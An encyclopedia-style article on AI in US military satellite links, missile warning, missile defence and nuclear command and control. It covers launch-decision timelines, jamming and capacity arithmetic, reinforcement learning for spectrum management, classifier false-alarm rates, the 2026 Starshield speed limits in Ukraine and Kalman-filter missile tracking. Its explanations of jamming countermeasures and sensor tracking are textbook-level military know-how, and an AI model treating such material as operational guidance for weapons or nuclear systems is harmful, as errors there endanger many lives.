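# Artificial intelligence in military satellite communications, missile defence and strategic command

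## How warning, satellite links, interceptors and nuclear orders connect

Military satellite communications, missile defence and strategic command are parts of the system a state uses to detect a missile attack, try to stop it and decide whether to respond. Strategic command is both the authority over nuclear forces and the organisations that exercise it. Armed forces have used computers throughout this system since the 1950s and are now adding newer kinds of artificial intelligence. The effects these can have depend on where in the system they are used. For example, a program that allocates satellite bandwidth raises different problems from one that advises a president.

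Most public detail concerns the United States. The nuclear part of its system is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends or withholds orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US system includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Nobody designed these as a whole, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades, programme by programme.

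The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* gives NC3 five functions, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, lists:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and working out how many missiles are coming and where they will land;
- adaptive nuclear planning, the reworking of prepared strike options to suit the crisis at hand;
- presidential decision-making conferencing, which puts the President in touch with commanders and advisers;
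- receipt and execution of presidential orders;
- management and direction of nuclear forces, so that commanders know what they have and can keep it ready.

Two requirements apply to all five. Positive control is the assurance that nuclear weapons will work when the President properly orders their use, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will ever use them without such an order. These requirements conflict, because a measure that speeds a genuine order may also speed a mistaken one. Some safeguards deliberately add delay. Most US nuclear weapons carry electronic locks that open only with an authenticated code, and Hays notes that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process and leave room for human oversight. Two people must also act together at critical steps, so that no officer can complete a launch alone.

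### From launch to presidential decision

An intercontinental missile flies in three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn and produce a hot plume that infrared satellites can detect. In the midcourse phase, by far the longest, the warhead coasts through space along with spent rocket parts and any decoys. In the terminal phase, roughly the last minute of a half-hour flight, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and falls on its target.

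In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimated minute by minute how the United States would handle a large Russian attack. Blair was a former missile launch officer writing from outside government, so his figures are informed approximations. Three organisations have the main roles in his account. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, watches for attack. US Strategic Command, near Omaha, is in charge of the nuclear forces. The National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, connects both with the President and sends out the President's orders.

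| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who or what handles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Missiles lift off and satellites detect their plumes | Infrared satellites, which pass data at once to NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon |
| By 4 | Officers report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers alert the President and call in advisers | Pentagon war room or Strategic Command, over secure conference links |
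| 9–10 | A briefing covers the threat, the response options and a recommendation | Commander of Strategic Command |
| 10–15 | Radars pick up the missiles in midcourse and computers refine the predicted targets | Ground radars and warning teams |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates | President, with any advisers who have joined |
| 17–20 | The President names an option and proves identity by code, and the launch order goes out | President and Pentagon war room |
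| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock their missiles and fire | Land-based missile crews |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | |

The boost phase lasts four to seven minutes in this estimate, so the satellites have done their main work before the President picks up the phone. They belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, whose core satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, high enough for each to observe a large part of the globe. The radars are in places including Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California. They matter because they bounce radio waves off solid objects, whereas the satellites sense heat, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. Specialists call confirmation by both types of sensor "dual phenomenology".

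In Blair's timeline, the President hears the options and a recommendation at minute 9 or 10. Radar confirmation, from the second sensor, comes between minutes 10 and 15, so it arrives during the deliberation and perhaps late in it. Hays reports concern among analysts that closing southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia left a gap in coverage of southern approaches, where confirmation would presumably be harder to get.

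Blair estimates that the President would have about seven minutes to think, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. The gap shows how uncertain such figures are, since each depends on a guess about how long officers would need to rule out a false alarm. The President's deadline depends on how long a launch takes. In Blair's timeline, the last missile leaves its silo ten minutes after the President's order, just as the first Russian warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from decision to Minuteman missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast would have a shorter flight and might leave only minutes for the whole process.

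This arithmetic assumes that the President wants to fire the land-based missiles before Russian warheads reach them, a practice called launch on warning. Nothing obliges a president to do so. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, argues that the familiar countdown misdescribes the process. In this account, officials move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, and a nuclear launch is one possible result, never the default. The pressure to decide within minutes comes mainly from the missiles in silos, which cannot move. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off without attacking anything. Even for the silos, Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only under a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, and they call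 such a strike extremely unlikely.

The two accounts are compatible. Blair describes the fastest route to a launch, while the congressional study explains why a president need not take it. The value of the time that AI is claimed to "buy" therefore depends on how fast the crisis moves. Two extra minutes would matter greatly on the fastest route but very little in a crisis that unfolds over hours or days.

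If the President gives an order, the Pentagon sends it as an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted text (Blair puts it at half the length of a tweet). The message goes out along several routes at once, because an attack may already have destroyed some of them. One route runs through the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which provide protected communications, meaning links built to keep working under jamming and, for strategic use, under nuclear effects. Another runs through Navy E-6B aircraft, which trail long wire antennas and transmit at very low frequencies that penetrate seawater, so submarines can listen while staying hidden. Crews then check the message against sealed codes they already hold.

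### Firing an interceptor and launching a nuclear weapon

The same attack also raises the question of whether the United States should try to shoot down the incoming warheads, which public debate often confuses with the first question. The American interceptors that guard against intercontinental attack are defensive missiles that carry no nuclear explosive and destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space. Military commanders can authorise an interceptor launch under rules their superiors approved beforehand, whereas a nuclear launch needs the President's own decision.

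Firing a nuclear missile by mistake has far worse consequences than firing an interceptor by mistake. An interceptor fired at a decoy or a false track wastes a scarce missile, and another country might misread its sensor data on the launch, but the launch does not by itself start a nuclear war. A nuclear missile fired in error probably would, and no one can recall or disable it in flight.

Missile defence has a harder deadline than nuclear retaliation, because an interceptor is useless once the warhead has landed. A president who trusts the submarines to survive can wait for the first detonation, or for much longer, and still retaliate. The planned US defence programme Golden Dome includes interceptors in orbit, which would have even less time. To hit a missile in its boost phase, they would have to act within the four to seven minutes that Blair gives for that phase, which is about when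 officers in his timeline are first trying to reach the President. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger reason to automate defence than to automate retaliation.

Much of the equipment, however, serves more than one mission. The infrared satellites that warn of nuclear attack also support missile defence, and engineers have upgraded the old early-warning radars to do the same. According to Hays, Army AN/TPY-2 radars and the Navy's Aegis ships, both built for missile defence, can also contribute tracking data to missile warning. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency communications satellites have nuclear certification, a formal check that a system will perform exactly as intended even under attack, but they mostly carry conventional military traffic. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, repeat an official finding that most NC3 systems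 support both nuclear and conventional missions.

An AI tool can thus become part of nuclear warning without anyone deciding to put it there. For example, engineers might install software on a radar to help interceptors tell warheads from debris. If the radar also feeds the warning centres, the software's mistakes may reach the officers who must state by minute 4 how confident they are that an attack is under way, or those who look for radar confirmation a few minutes later. Whether that happens depends on how engineers separate the data streams, and the rules for certifying nuclear systems are classified.

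### Old automation and new

Machines have filtered this information almost from the start. In the 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, to defend against Soviet bombers. Its computers processed radar reports and helped direct fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Cortino and Murphy count it among the first computer networks.

The Soviet intercontinental missile of 1957 could arrive in under thirty minutes, and the existing Arctic radar line could not detect it. The Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, three large radar sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Cortino and Murphy date its completion to 1961 and Hays to 1967. Around 1970, the Defense Support Program added satellites that watched for the heat of missile launches across the globe, so the country could compare two kinds of sensor. Two false alarms, in 1979 and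 1980, pushed the Pentagon to spell out the value of independent sources. So people have not interpreted raw warning data alone for a very long time, if ever, and AI changes the kind of machine between them and the data.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that engineers wrote out in full. For example, a program might raise an alert whenever an infrared source exceeds a set brightness and moves like a rocket. Engineers can read the rule to find out why it raised an alert, but it will still fail in situations they did not foresee.

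Machine learning replaces written rules with rules that a computer derives from examples. Developers might supply thousands of radar returns labelled "warhead" or "decoy", and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model may learn patterns that no engineer could have written down, but gaps in the examples also limit what it learns. The gap here is severe because no one has ever recorded a full-scale nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on tests, ordinary launches and simulations.

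A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on text to generate text. It could summarise intelligence reports or draft a list of options for a briefing. It can also produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, which makes its errors harder to spot than a blank screen or an impossible radar track. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, selecting each one and using other software to carry it out. An agent with network access could send a message that a language model alone could only draft for an officer to send.

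How a system works does not determine how much authority it has, since a simple rule can trigger a weapon while an advanced model may be limited to advice. The usual terms for authority describe a human as in, on or out of the "loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the standard American definition to the Department of Defense in 2012. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human supervision.

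These terms come from debates about weapons that choose targets, and they fit nuclear command imperfectly. In Blair's timeline, people are in the loop at every step. Warning teams state their confidence, the President chooses, and crews authenticate the order and fire. Much of the software runs before any of those steps, as decision support that filters, ranks, predicts or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. A bad filter in the first minute could give a president a false picture of the attack at minute 10, even though the president still has complete authority over the launch. The Arms Control Association reports that nuclear-armed states broadly endorse human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but have no agreed definitions or guidelines for the AI tools that inform it.

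## AI in military satellite communications

Armed forces sort satellite links by how much interference they must survive. Wideband links carry the most data, including drone video and routine traffic, but have little protection. Protected tactical links carry less so that troops, ships and aircraft can keep communicating when an opponent jams their signals with radio noise. Strategic protected links, which carry a president's nuclear orders, must withstand both jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions, and they carry the least data.

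The United States is buying new satellites for all three layers.

| Programme | Main use | Satellites | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Tactical Satcom – Global (PTS-G), Swarm 1 | Wideband and protected tactical links | Two, in geosynchronous orbit | In production |
| Space Data Network Backbone | High-capacity data transport | Total undisclosed, in low Earth orbit | Working prototype due by the end of 2027 |
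| Evolved Strategic Satcom | Strategic protected links | Two, with an option for two more | First deliveries due by 2031 |

Protected Tactical Satcom-Global (PTS-G) is as much a wideband system as a protected one. *U.S. Space Force advances satellite communications modernization*, Space Systems Command's announcement of contracts worth $437.7 million with Viasat and Intelsat General, puts service to existing wideband users before protection against jamming. The satellites use a "transponded" design: each one receives a signal, shifts it to another frequency and sends it back down without decoding it. This lets troops keep the terminals they already own, but a satellite can relay jamming along with the message. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the Protected Tactical Waveform, a signal format that newer terminals use to resist interference.

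The Space Data Network is the Space Force's planned central network for connecting sensors with weapons. Space Systems Command awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion to speed up work on the network's backbone, the satellites that will carry data in bulk between the other parts. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the design derives from Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink internet service. Budget documents cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for 'Backbone' of New Data Network* show plans to buy 13 satellites in 2026 and 21 in 2027. Officials would not confirm how many satellites the backbone will need or whether the prototype will use new ones.

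Evolved Strategic Satcom will take over the nuclear role of the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites. Space Systems Command awarded Boeing $2.8 billion for the first two spacecraft, which the Space Force expects to begin service by 2032, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* (the article's text gives the higher figure). The Space Force is now separating the tactical and strategic traffic that AEHF satellites carry together, which could affect how a nuclear state interprets an attack on one of the satellites. Via Satellite's *Space Force Awards SpaceX $2.3 Billion Contract for Space Data Network* (2026) puts the Space Force's 2027 budget request for satellite communications at $9.8 billion.

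### Official requests and vendors' claims

AI features much less in official documents on these programmes than the general talk of AI in space might suggest. The PTS-G announcement does not mention it, and the summary of the Boeing award, which concerns the continuity of the nuclear mission, describes no role for it. The backbone will need automated routing because satellites in low orbit pass out of a terminal's view within minutes, but ordinary routing software can manage that without machine learning.

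The Space Force has a general plan for AI. In Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, the command's data and AI officer, Bartley Stewart, divides AI tools into those for everyone, those for a profession such as procurement, and those for a single military mission. The examples of the last group are software that studies signs of a coming space launch and software that helps a warning unit identify a missile, neither of which manages a communications link.

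The clearest official description of AI for satellite links is the U.S. Air Force's request for proposals, *Resilient Military Communications (MilCom)* (2025). In May 2025 the Air Force invited companies to offer AI that detects and classifies interference, predicts an opponent's use of the radio spectrum, plans frequencies automatically and reroutes traffic. It wanted prototypes that companies had already demonstrated in realistic conditions. One measure of success was a reduction in manual spectrum allocation, which suggests that people were still doing much of this work by hand. None of the measures includes a number. For example, the Air Force asked for "increased accuracy" in classifying threats without stating the accuracy of its current tools.

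A more modest use of AI would be to reduce the amount of data sent. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Satcom Innovation Critical as Battlefield Expands to Space*, Colonel Arun Shankar, who ran satellite communications at US Space Command, suggested processing sensor data where it is collected and transmitting only the result. A drone with 100 megabytes of images needs 80 seconds to send them over a link of 10 megabits per second (Mb/s), but less than one second to send a one-megabyte summary. The drawback is that an analyst receiving the summary cannot look for anything the software left out.

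AnySignal, a radio company that the Space Force has selected to supply a jam-resistant network, advertises radios that detect jamming, adjust their own links and reroute data with "zero packet loss". Its announcement, carried in SatNow's *Space Force Awards AnySignal to Fortify MILSATCOM Against Electronic Warfare*, gives no test conditions for that claim. The claim cannot hold in general, because some data will not arrive if an opponent jams every available route strongly enough. The contract is partly for "validating" the system, so the Space Force evidently does not regard its performance as proven. The company calls its radios intelligent and autonomous but does not claim that they use machine learning, and fixed rules can produce the same behaviour.

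There is good evidence that the US military wants AI to manage satellite links and that companies are selling products to do this. However, none of these documents shows a machine-learning system managing a military satellite link in regular service.

### The link-management loop

Whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning, software that manages a link repeats the same four steps.

1. **Sense the spectrum.** Receivers measure how much power arrives at each frequency over time. The software combines this with the link's error rate, the position of the satellite and the amount of data waiting to go out.
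2. **Classify the interference.** From these measurements the software estimates the cause of a problem. The output might be a 70% probability of deliberate jamming, 20% of a badly adjusted friendly transmitter and 10% of heavy rain.
3. **Choose a response.** The software can change the frequency, point an antenna beam elsewhere, raise the power, use a slower but sturdier code, or send the data by another route.
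4. **Check the result.** The software compares the new error rate with the one it predicted. If the change did not help, it tries something else or returns to a safe default setting.

Classifying the cause of a signal problem matters because the remedies differ. More power may get a signal through rain, but if a friendly transmitter is using the same frequency, more power would worsen the interference for both users, and it would be better to phone the other operator.

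Machine learning could do the classifying, the choosing or both, and the division affects how much authority the software has. A classifier that shows its estimate to a network operator is decision support. If the software also changes the frequency, the operator is on the loop at best. At several changes a second, the operator can only set limits beforehand and read a log afterwards. That may be acceptable for a frequency change, which is easy to reverse, but dropping a user from the network to make room for another is a more serious decision.

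### How much capacity a good response saves

Engineers estimate the most data a link can carry with a formula that derives from Claude Shannon's work of 1948:

C = B log₂(1 + S/(N + J))

C is the capacity, B is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency range in use), S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, N is the power of natural noise and J is the power of the jamming. The formula treats jamming as additional noise. Real links fall somewhat short of the capacity it gives.

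Without jamming, a link with a bandwidth of 10 megahertz, a signal power of 15 and a noise power of 1, measured in the same unit, has a capacity of 10 × log₂(16), or 40 Mb/s. If jamming with a power of 14 reaches the receiver, the jamming and noise together equal the signal, and the capacity falls to 10 × log₂(2), or 10 Mb/s.

One remedy is antenna nulling, in which an antenna with several elements combines their signals so that whatever arrives from one direction largely cancels out. If the software points this "null" at the jammer and cuts J from 14 to 2, the capacity recovers to 10 × log₂(6), or about 26 Mb/s.

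| Situation | Signal (S) | Jamming (J) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 15 | 0 | 40 Mb/s |
| Jamming, no response | 15 | 14 | 10 Mb/s |
| Nulling | 15 | 2 | 26 Mb/s |
| Nulling that also weakens the wanted signal | 6 | 2 | 16 Mb/s |
| Five times the transmitter power, no nulling | 75 | 14 | 26 Mb/s |

The last two rows show why the choice is not obvious. If a friendly terminal is close to the jammer, the null also weakens that terminal's signal, and more than half of the benefit is lost. Raising the power fivefold works as well as good nulling, but a small terminal may not have enough power, and a stronger transmission is easier for an opponent to locate. Moving to a clean frequency would restore the full 40 Mb/s, if one is free.

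A short program could compare the options in this example without AI, because the jammer's power and position are given. Machine learning might help in practice, where the software has to estimate both from noisy measurements, for many users at once, while an opponent changes them.

### Optimisation and reinforcement learning

Managing a whole network is a constrained optimisation problem: find the best choice that breaks none of the rules. Let *a* stand for a complete set of choices, giving every user a frequency, a beam, a power level and a route. The software then looks for the *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

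w₁ × min(C₁, D₁) + w₂ × min(C₂, D₂) + … for every user

Here C is the capacity that a user would get under *a*, D is the amount that user needs, and w is a weight for the importance of the traffic. Taking the smaller of C and D means that capacity beyond what a user needs earns no credit. The choice must also satisfy limits such as these:

- total power stays within what the satellite can supply;
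- every transmission uses a permitted frequency;
- each essential user gets at least a guaranteed minimum capacity;
- urgent messages arrive within a set time.

Suppose two users want the one free channel. User A is being jammed and would get 10 Mb/s from it, while user B would get 40 Mb/s. With equal weights, the software gives the channel to B, which may be a terrible result if A is sending missile-warning data. A gets the channel only if its weight is more than four times B's, and whoever set the weights may not have foreseen such strong jamming. A guaranteed minimum for A avoids the problem, because video traffic then can't displace the warning data, however much of it there is.

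The number of possible choices grows very fast. With 20 users, ten channels and four beams, there are 40²⁰ combinations, about a 1 followed by 32 zeros, before considering power or routes. Engineers have long used shortcuts that find good answers without checking them all. Reinforcement learning is another approach. A program tries actions in a training environment, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action. For a satellite network, the parts might be:

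- **State:** the measured spectrum, error rates, waiting traffic, satellite positions, remaining battery charge and the last action taken.
- **Action:** a new setting for frequency, beam, power, code or route.
- **Reward:** the data delivered, weighted by importance, minus penalties for delay, energy use and needless switching.
- **Limits:** the same constraints as before, which a separate program should enforce.

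Training maximizes the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. This rewards planning ahead. For example, the program might use a slower channel now to save the battery for a satellite pass in ten minutes.

Enforcing limits separately from the reward is important because a program may still take a penalized action if the gain elsewhere is large enough. A filter that removes forbidden actions before the program chooses gives much firmer assurance, provided the filter's rules are right.

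Training is a harder problem because the program learns by trying bad actions as well as good ones, which nobody would allow on a link that carries nuclear orders. Engineers therefore train it mainly in simulation, against an opponent that behaves the way they expect a real one to.

### Reading a claimed improvement

The benefit of a learned system depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a radio can use ten channels, each carrying 40 Mb/s when clear and 10 Mb/s when jammed, as in the earlier example, and an opponent can jam one at a time. A radio that stays on the jammed channel gets 10 Mb/s. A radio that hops at random lands on the jammed channel a tenth of the time, so it averages 37 Mb/s. If the opponent follows a regular pattern, a learned radio might predict it, avoid the jamming and get 40 Mb/s.

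The learned radio has four times the capacity of a conventional radio and 8% more than random hopping, a simple technique that uses no machine learning. The second comparison is the useful one because military radios already hop. An opponent who can predict the learned radio's next frequency can also jam it every time and push its capacity back to 10 Mb/s, whereas nobody can predict a properly random hop. A fair test therefore needs a strong conventional baseline and an opponent that adapts.

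Where the test takes place also matters. A simulation can run millions of cases but includes only the effects its developers modelled. Ground tests with real radios add hardware faults and imperfect measurements. Tests in orbit add the satellite's motion, its limited computing power and real traffic from other users. In its request, the Air Force accepted either simulated or live demonstrations for several goals, so a company could meet those goals without using a satellite. Neither that request nor AnySignal's announcement reports a measured gain over a conventional radio.

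### How automated link management fails

A classifier can only choose among the labels it has learned. If a type of interference was absent from its training examples, it may assign the nearest familiar label with high confidence and apply the wrong remedy. Engineers can add an "unknown" label for signals that resemble nothing in the examples, but it is hard to decide how readily the software should use it. If the software uses it too often, operators must do the manual work that the system was supposed to remove.

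An opponent can also exploit the classifier by transmitting a signal that is too weak to overpower the link but looks like the start of jamming, so that the software abandons a good channel for a worse one. This works best against software that reacts quickly. Requiring an actual loss of data before each switch gives some protection, but it slows the response to real jamming.

Wrong priorities are harder to notice than other failures because every component works as intended. Priority weights that suit peacetime may be badly wrong in the first minutes of a war, when a normally silent user has the most important message on the network. A dashboard showing high total capacity would not show that this message was waiting in a queue.

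A constellation of thousands of satellites easily survives the loss of a few, but a fault in software they share can affect all of them at once. In July 2025 an internal software failure caused a global Starlink outage. In The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that the service went down across the entire front at 10:41 p.m. and was restored by about 1:05 a.m. Some units flew combat missions without a video feed. Nothing in that account involves AI, but a learned controller sent to every satellite in one update would have the same weakness. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a few satellites first and keeping a simple older controller on board.

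Software may mislabel natural faults as attacks. When attacks are rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose one in every 100 disruptions is deliberate, and the classifier recognises 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of natural faults. Among 10,000 disruptions, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 natural faults, so about five in six of its attack warnings would be false. These errors matter little if the software only changes frequency, which is also a sensible response to solar noise, but they matter much more if a commander receives the warnings as evidence that another country is attacking US satellites.

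### The Starshield disruptions in Ukraine

Satellite links sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the radio spectrum. On 13 and 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield terminals on their drones lost the connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, as saying that the armed forces had received no warning. A commentator in the article added that ordinary Starlink had already stopped working on drones at such speeds in 2025, which left Starshield as the remaining option.

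Ukraine has about 200,000 Starlink terminals but only a few thousand on Starshield, The Insider reports. The Starshield group matters because it includes fast interceptor drones, which Ukraine flies into Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and medium-range drones that strike targets in occupied territory. Refinery strikes deep inside Russia do not depend on Starshield because it does not operate there, according to the Reuters explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* in the Arizona Daily Star.

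Accounts of the length of the first disruption differ. A regimental commander said in AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* that it lasted one day and that his unit lost several drones as a result. Others said limits lasted longer, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not announce until 24 October that both services were working at over 400 kilometres per hour, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

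The trouble returned in November. A Ukrainian official told Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, that the effect had grown over three days until every mission was failing. President Zelensky called the problem systematic rather than random. According to his remarks in Cook (2026), *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, SpaceX told Ukraine there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but he did not believe this. Later that month, military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* said the cap applied only over land that Russia holds. If they are right, a technical fault is unlikely, because it would have to follow the front line. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said speed limits remained, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the system as working,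 according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.

The military effect is also uncertain. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calculated that Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% during the October limits, according to Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026). The November accounts describe a collapse, but the two may be consistent, since they concern different weeks and the rate presumably includes drones shot down by fighter aircraft and other weapons. The calculation also covers only eleven days, too short a period to put much weight on a change of about three percentage points.

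Who imposed the October limits is still disputed. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026), the original Reuters report, relies on two US officials and a Western official, all anonymous. They said Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but did not identify who in the White House made the decision or who carried it out. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else did.

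Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, said the US government owned and controlled Starshield and made any decision to slow it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied on 20 October that Washington had given an order and said the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown personally, according to the Reuters explainer. The Economist, as relayed in UNIAN's *Маск перекладає провину*, quoted a US government source who said that the decision bypassed the Defense Department and that SpaceX restored part of the service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance.

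Musk's statements have added to the confusion. On 24 October he accused Ukraine of violating commercial Starlink's terms of service by using it for lethal strikes, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Cybernews took this as an admission that he had ordered the restriction on Starshield, but The Indian Express and Cook report that he denied responsibility for the Starshield limits. The safest reading is that he acknowledged a change only to the commercial service.

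Nobody in these accounts attributes the disruptions to AI. The competing explanations are an order from the White House, a decision by Musk and a technical problem. A fixed rule would also produce a cut-off at a set speed in a set area. The episode is relevant to AI because it shows a limit of any link-management software. A radio using machine learning could have tried every frequency and power level without restoring the connection, because the obstacle was a lack of permission to use the network. It might also have misclassified the loss of connection as jamming.

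SpaceX had reportedly used this kind of control before. A Reuters investigation, republished by Mint as *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, cites three people who said that Musk had coverage cut during a Ukrainian offensive, which switched off at least a hundred terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. In early 2026 the company used the same control to Ukraine's benefit, cutting off Russian forces that were using its terminals. According to military analysts in Kitachayev (2026), *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*, this seriously affected Russian communications.

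How far this applies to American forces depends on what "Starshield" means. Hindustan Times' *Starshield, the SpaceX satellite service Ukraine's drones rely on*, citing Bloomberg, distinguishes a communications service that SpaceX sells to governments and runs over its own Starlink satellites from a separate network of satellites that the US government owns and operates. Ukraine appears to use the first. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, describes it in a letter to Musk as a service that the US government buys and that runs on the commercial constellation. The Space Data Network Backbone will be the second kind, since Space Systems Command says the government will own and operate it.

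The events in Ukraine therefore do not show that SpaceX could slow the backbone. Government ownership may not prevent this, however, if the government relies on the company to write the software, fix faults and launch replacements. Himes doubts that ownership is enough. He asked SpaceX whether it had changed the service on its own, and he warned the director of national intelligence that his committee could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026). Dependence also has a commercial side. The Reuters explainer describes a dispute earlier in 2026 in which SpaceX argued that some military drone users paying about $5,000 per terminal for Starlink should have been buying Starshield at five times the price.

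Network designers can treat the ownership of links as another constraint. Software that only maximises capacity will send everything over a commercial link at 40 Mb/s and leave a government link at 10 Mb/s idle until the commercial link is lost. Requiring every essential message to have routes under at least two independent owners would prevent this. It would also add expense and use up some capacity during normal operations, so armies tend to recognise the need for it late. Ukrainian drone officers told The Economist that they were already moving to backup systems, mostly drones that relay signals for other drones, and that these made their operations more complicated.

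## AI in tracking missiles and recognising decoys

The sensors that follow missiles will send some of the most urgent traffic on these satellite networks. Each reading is a slightly inaccurate measurement of a heat source or radar echo at one moment. Before anyone can aim an interceptor, software has to combine the readings into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and speed. It then has to estimate whether the object is a warhead. Engineers solved much of the tracking problem decades ago without machine learning. Recognising a warhead among decoys is much harder, and better software can help only if the sensors pick up a real difference between the two.

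### From measurements to a track

An infrared satellite measures direction and brightness but not distance, so its reading can only place a missile along a line. A second satellite, looking from another angle, provides a second line, and the missile is where the two cross. A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the missile is moving towards or away from the antenna.

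In the first step, detection, the software keeps any reading stronger than a set threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter objects but lets in more noise. The software then decides which track each detection belongs to, a step called association, and usually considers only detections near a track's predicted position. When many objects fly close together, it can confuse two of them, and a track that began on the warhead may continue on a piece of debris.

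Prediction and update follow, usually with a method that Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. For movement along a single line, the Kalman filter works like this:

- Prediction: p = x + vt
- Weight: K = P/(P + R)
- Update: new x = p + K(z − p)

Here x is the last estimate of position, v is the speed, t is the time since that estimate and z is the new measurement. P and R are the variances (the squares of the typical errors) of the prediction and the measurement, so K gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

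Suppose a track puts a missile 1,000 kilometres along its path, moving at 7 kilometres per second. One second later the filter predicts 1,007 kilometres, with a typical error of 2 kilometres, so the variance P is 4. The radar measures 1,010 kilometres, with a typical error of 1 kilometre, so its variance R is 1. The gain K is P/(P + R), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 1,007 + 0.8 × 3, or 1,009.4 kilometres. The new variance is (1 − K)P, or 0.8, so the typical error is about 0.9 kilometres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar.

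The full version does the same in three dimensions and also corrects the speed. Before each prediction, it adds some uncertainty, called process noise, to allow for motion the model leaves out. It adds very little for a warhead coasting through space, because gravity determines almost all of the warhead's path. No other method has a smaller average squared error when motion follows a known linear rule and errors follow a bell curve. A coasting warhead nearly meets those conditions over short intervals, so machine learning has little to add.

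### Manoeuvring weapons and learned models

A hypersonic glide vehicle is a warhead that a rocket accelerates to more than five times the speed of sound. It then glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. An unexpected turn with acceleration a moves the vehicle about ½at² away from its predicted position in time t. At 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice the acceleration of gravity, the error is one kilometre after ten seconds and 36 kilometres after a minute, so an interceptor that takes minutes to arrive may be heading for the wrong place.

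Engineers can raise the process noise so that the filter follows new measurements more closely, but the track then becomes less steady when the vehicle flies straight. A common solution is to run several filters at once, each with a different model of motion, and give most weight to the one that best predicted the latest measurements.

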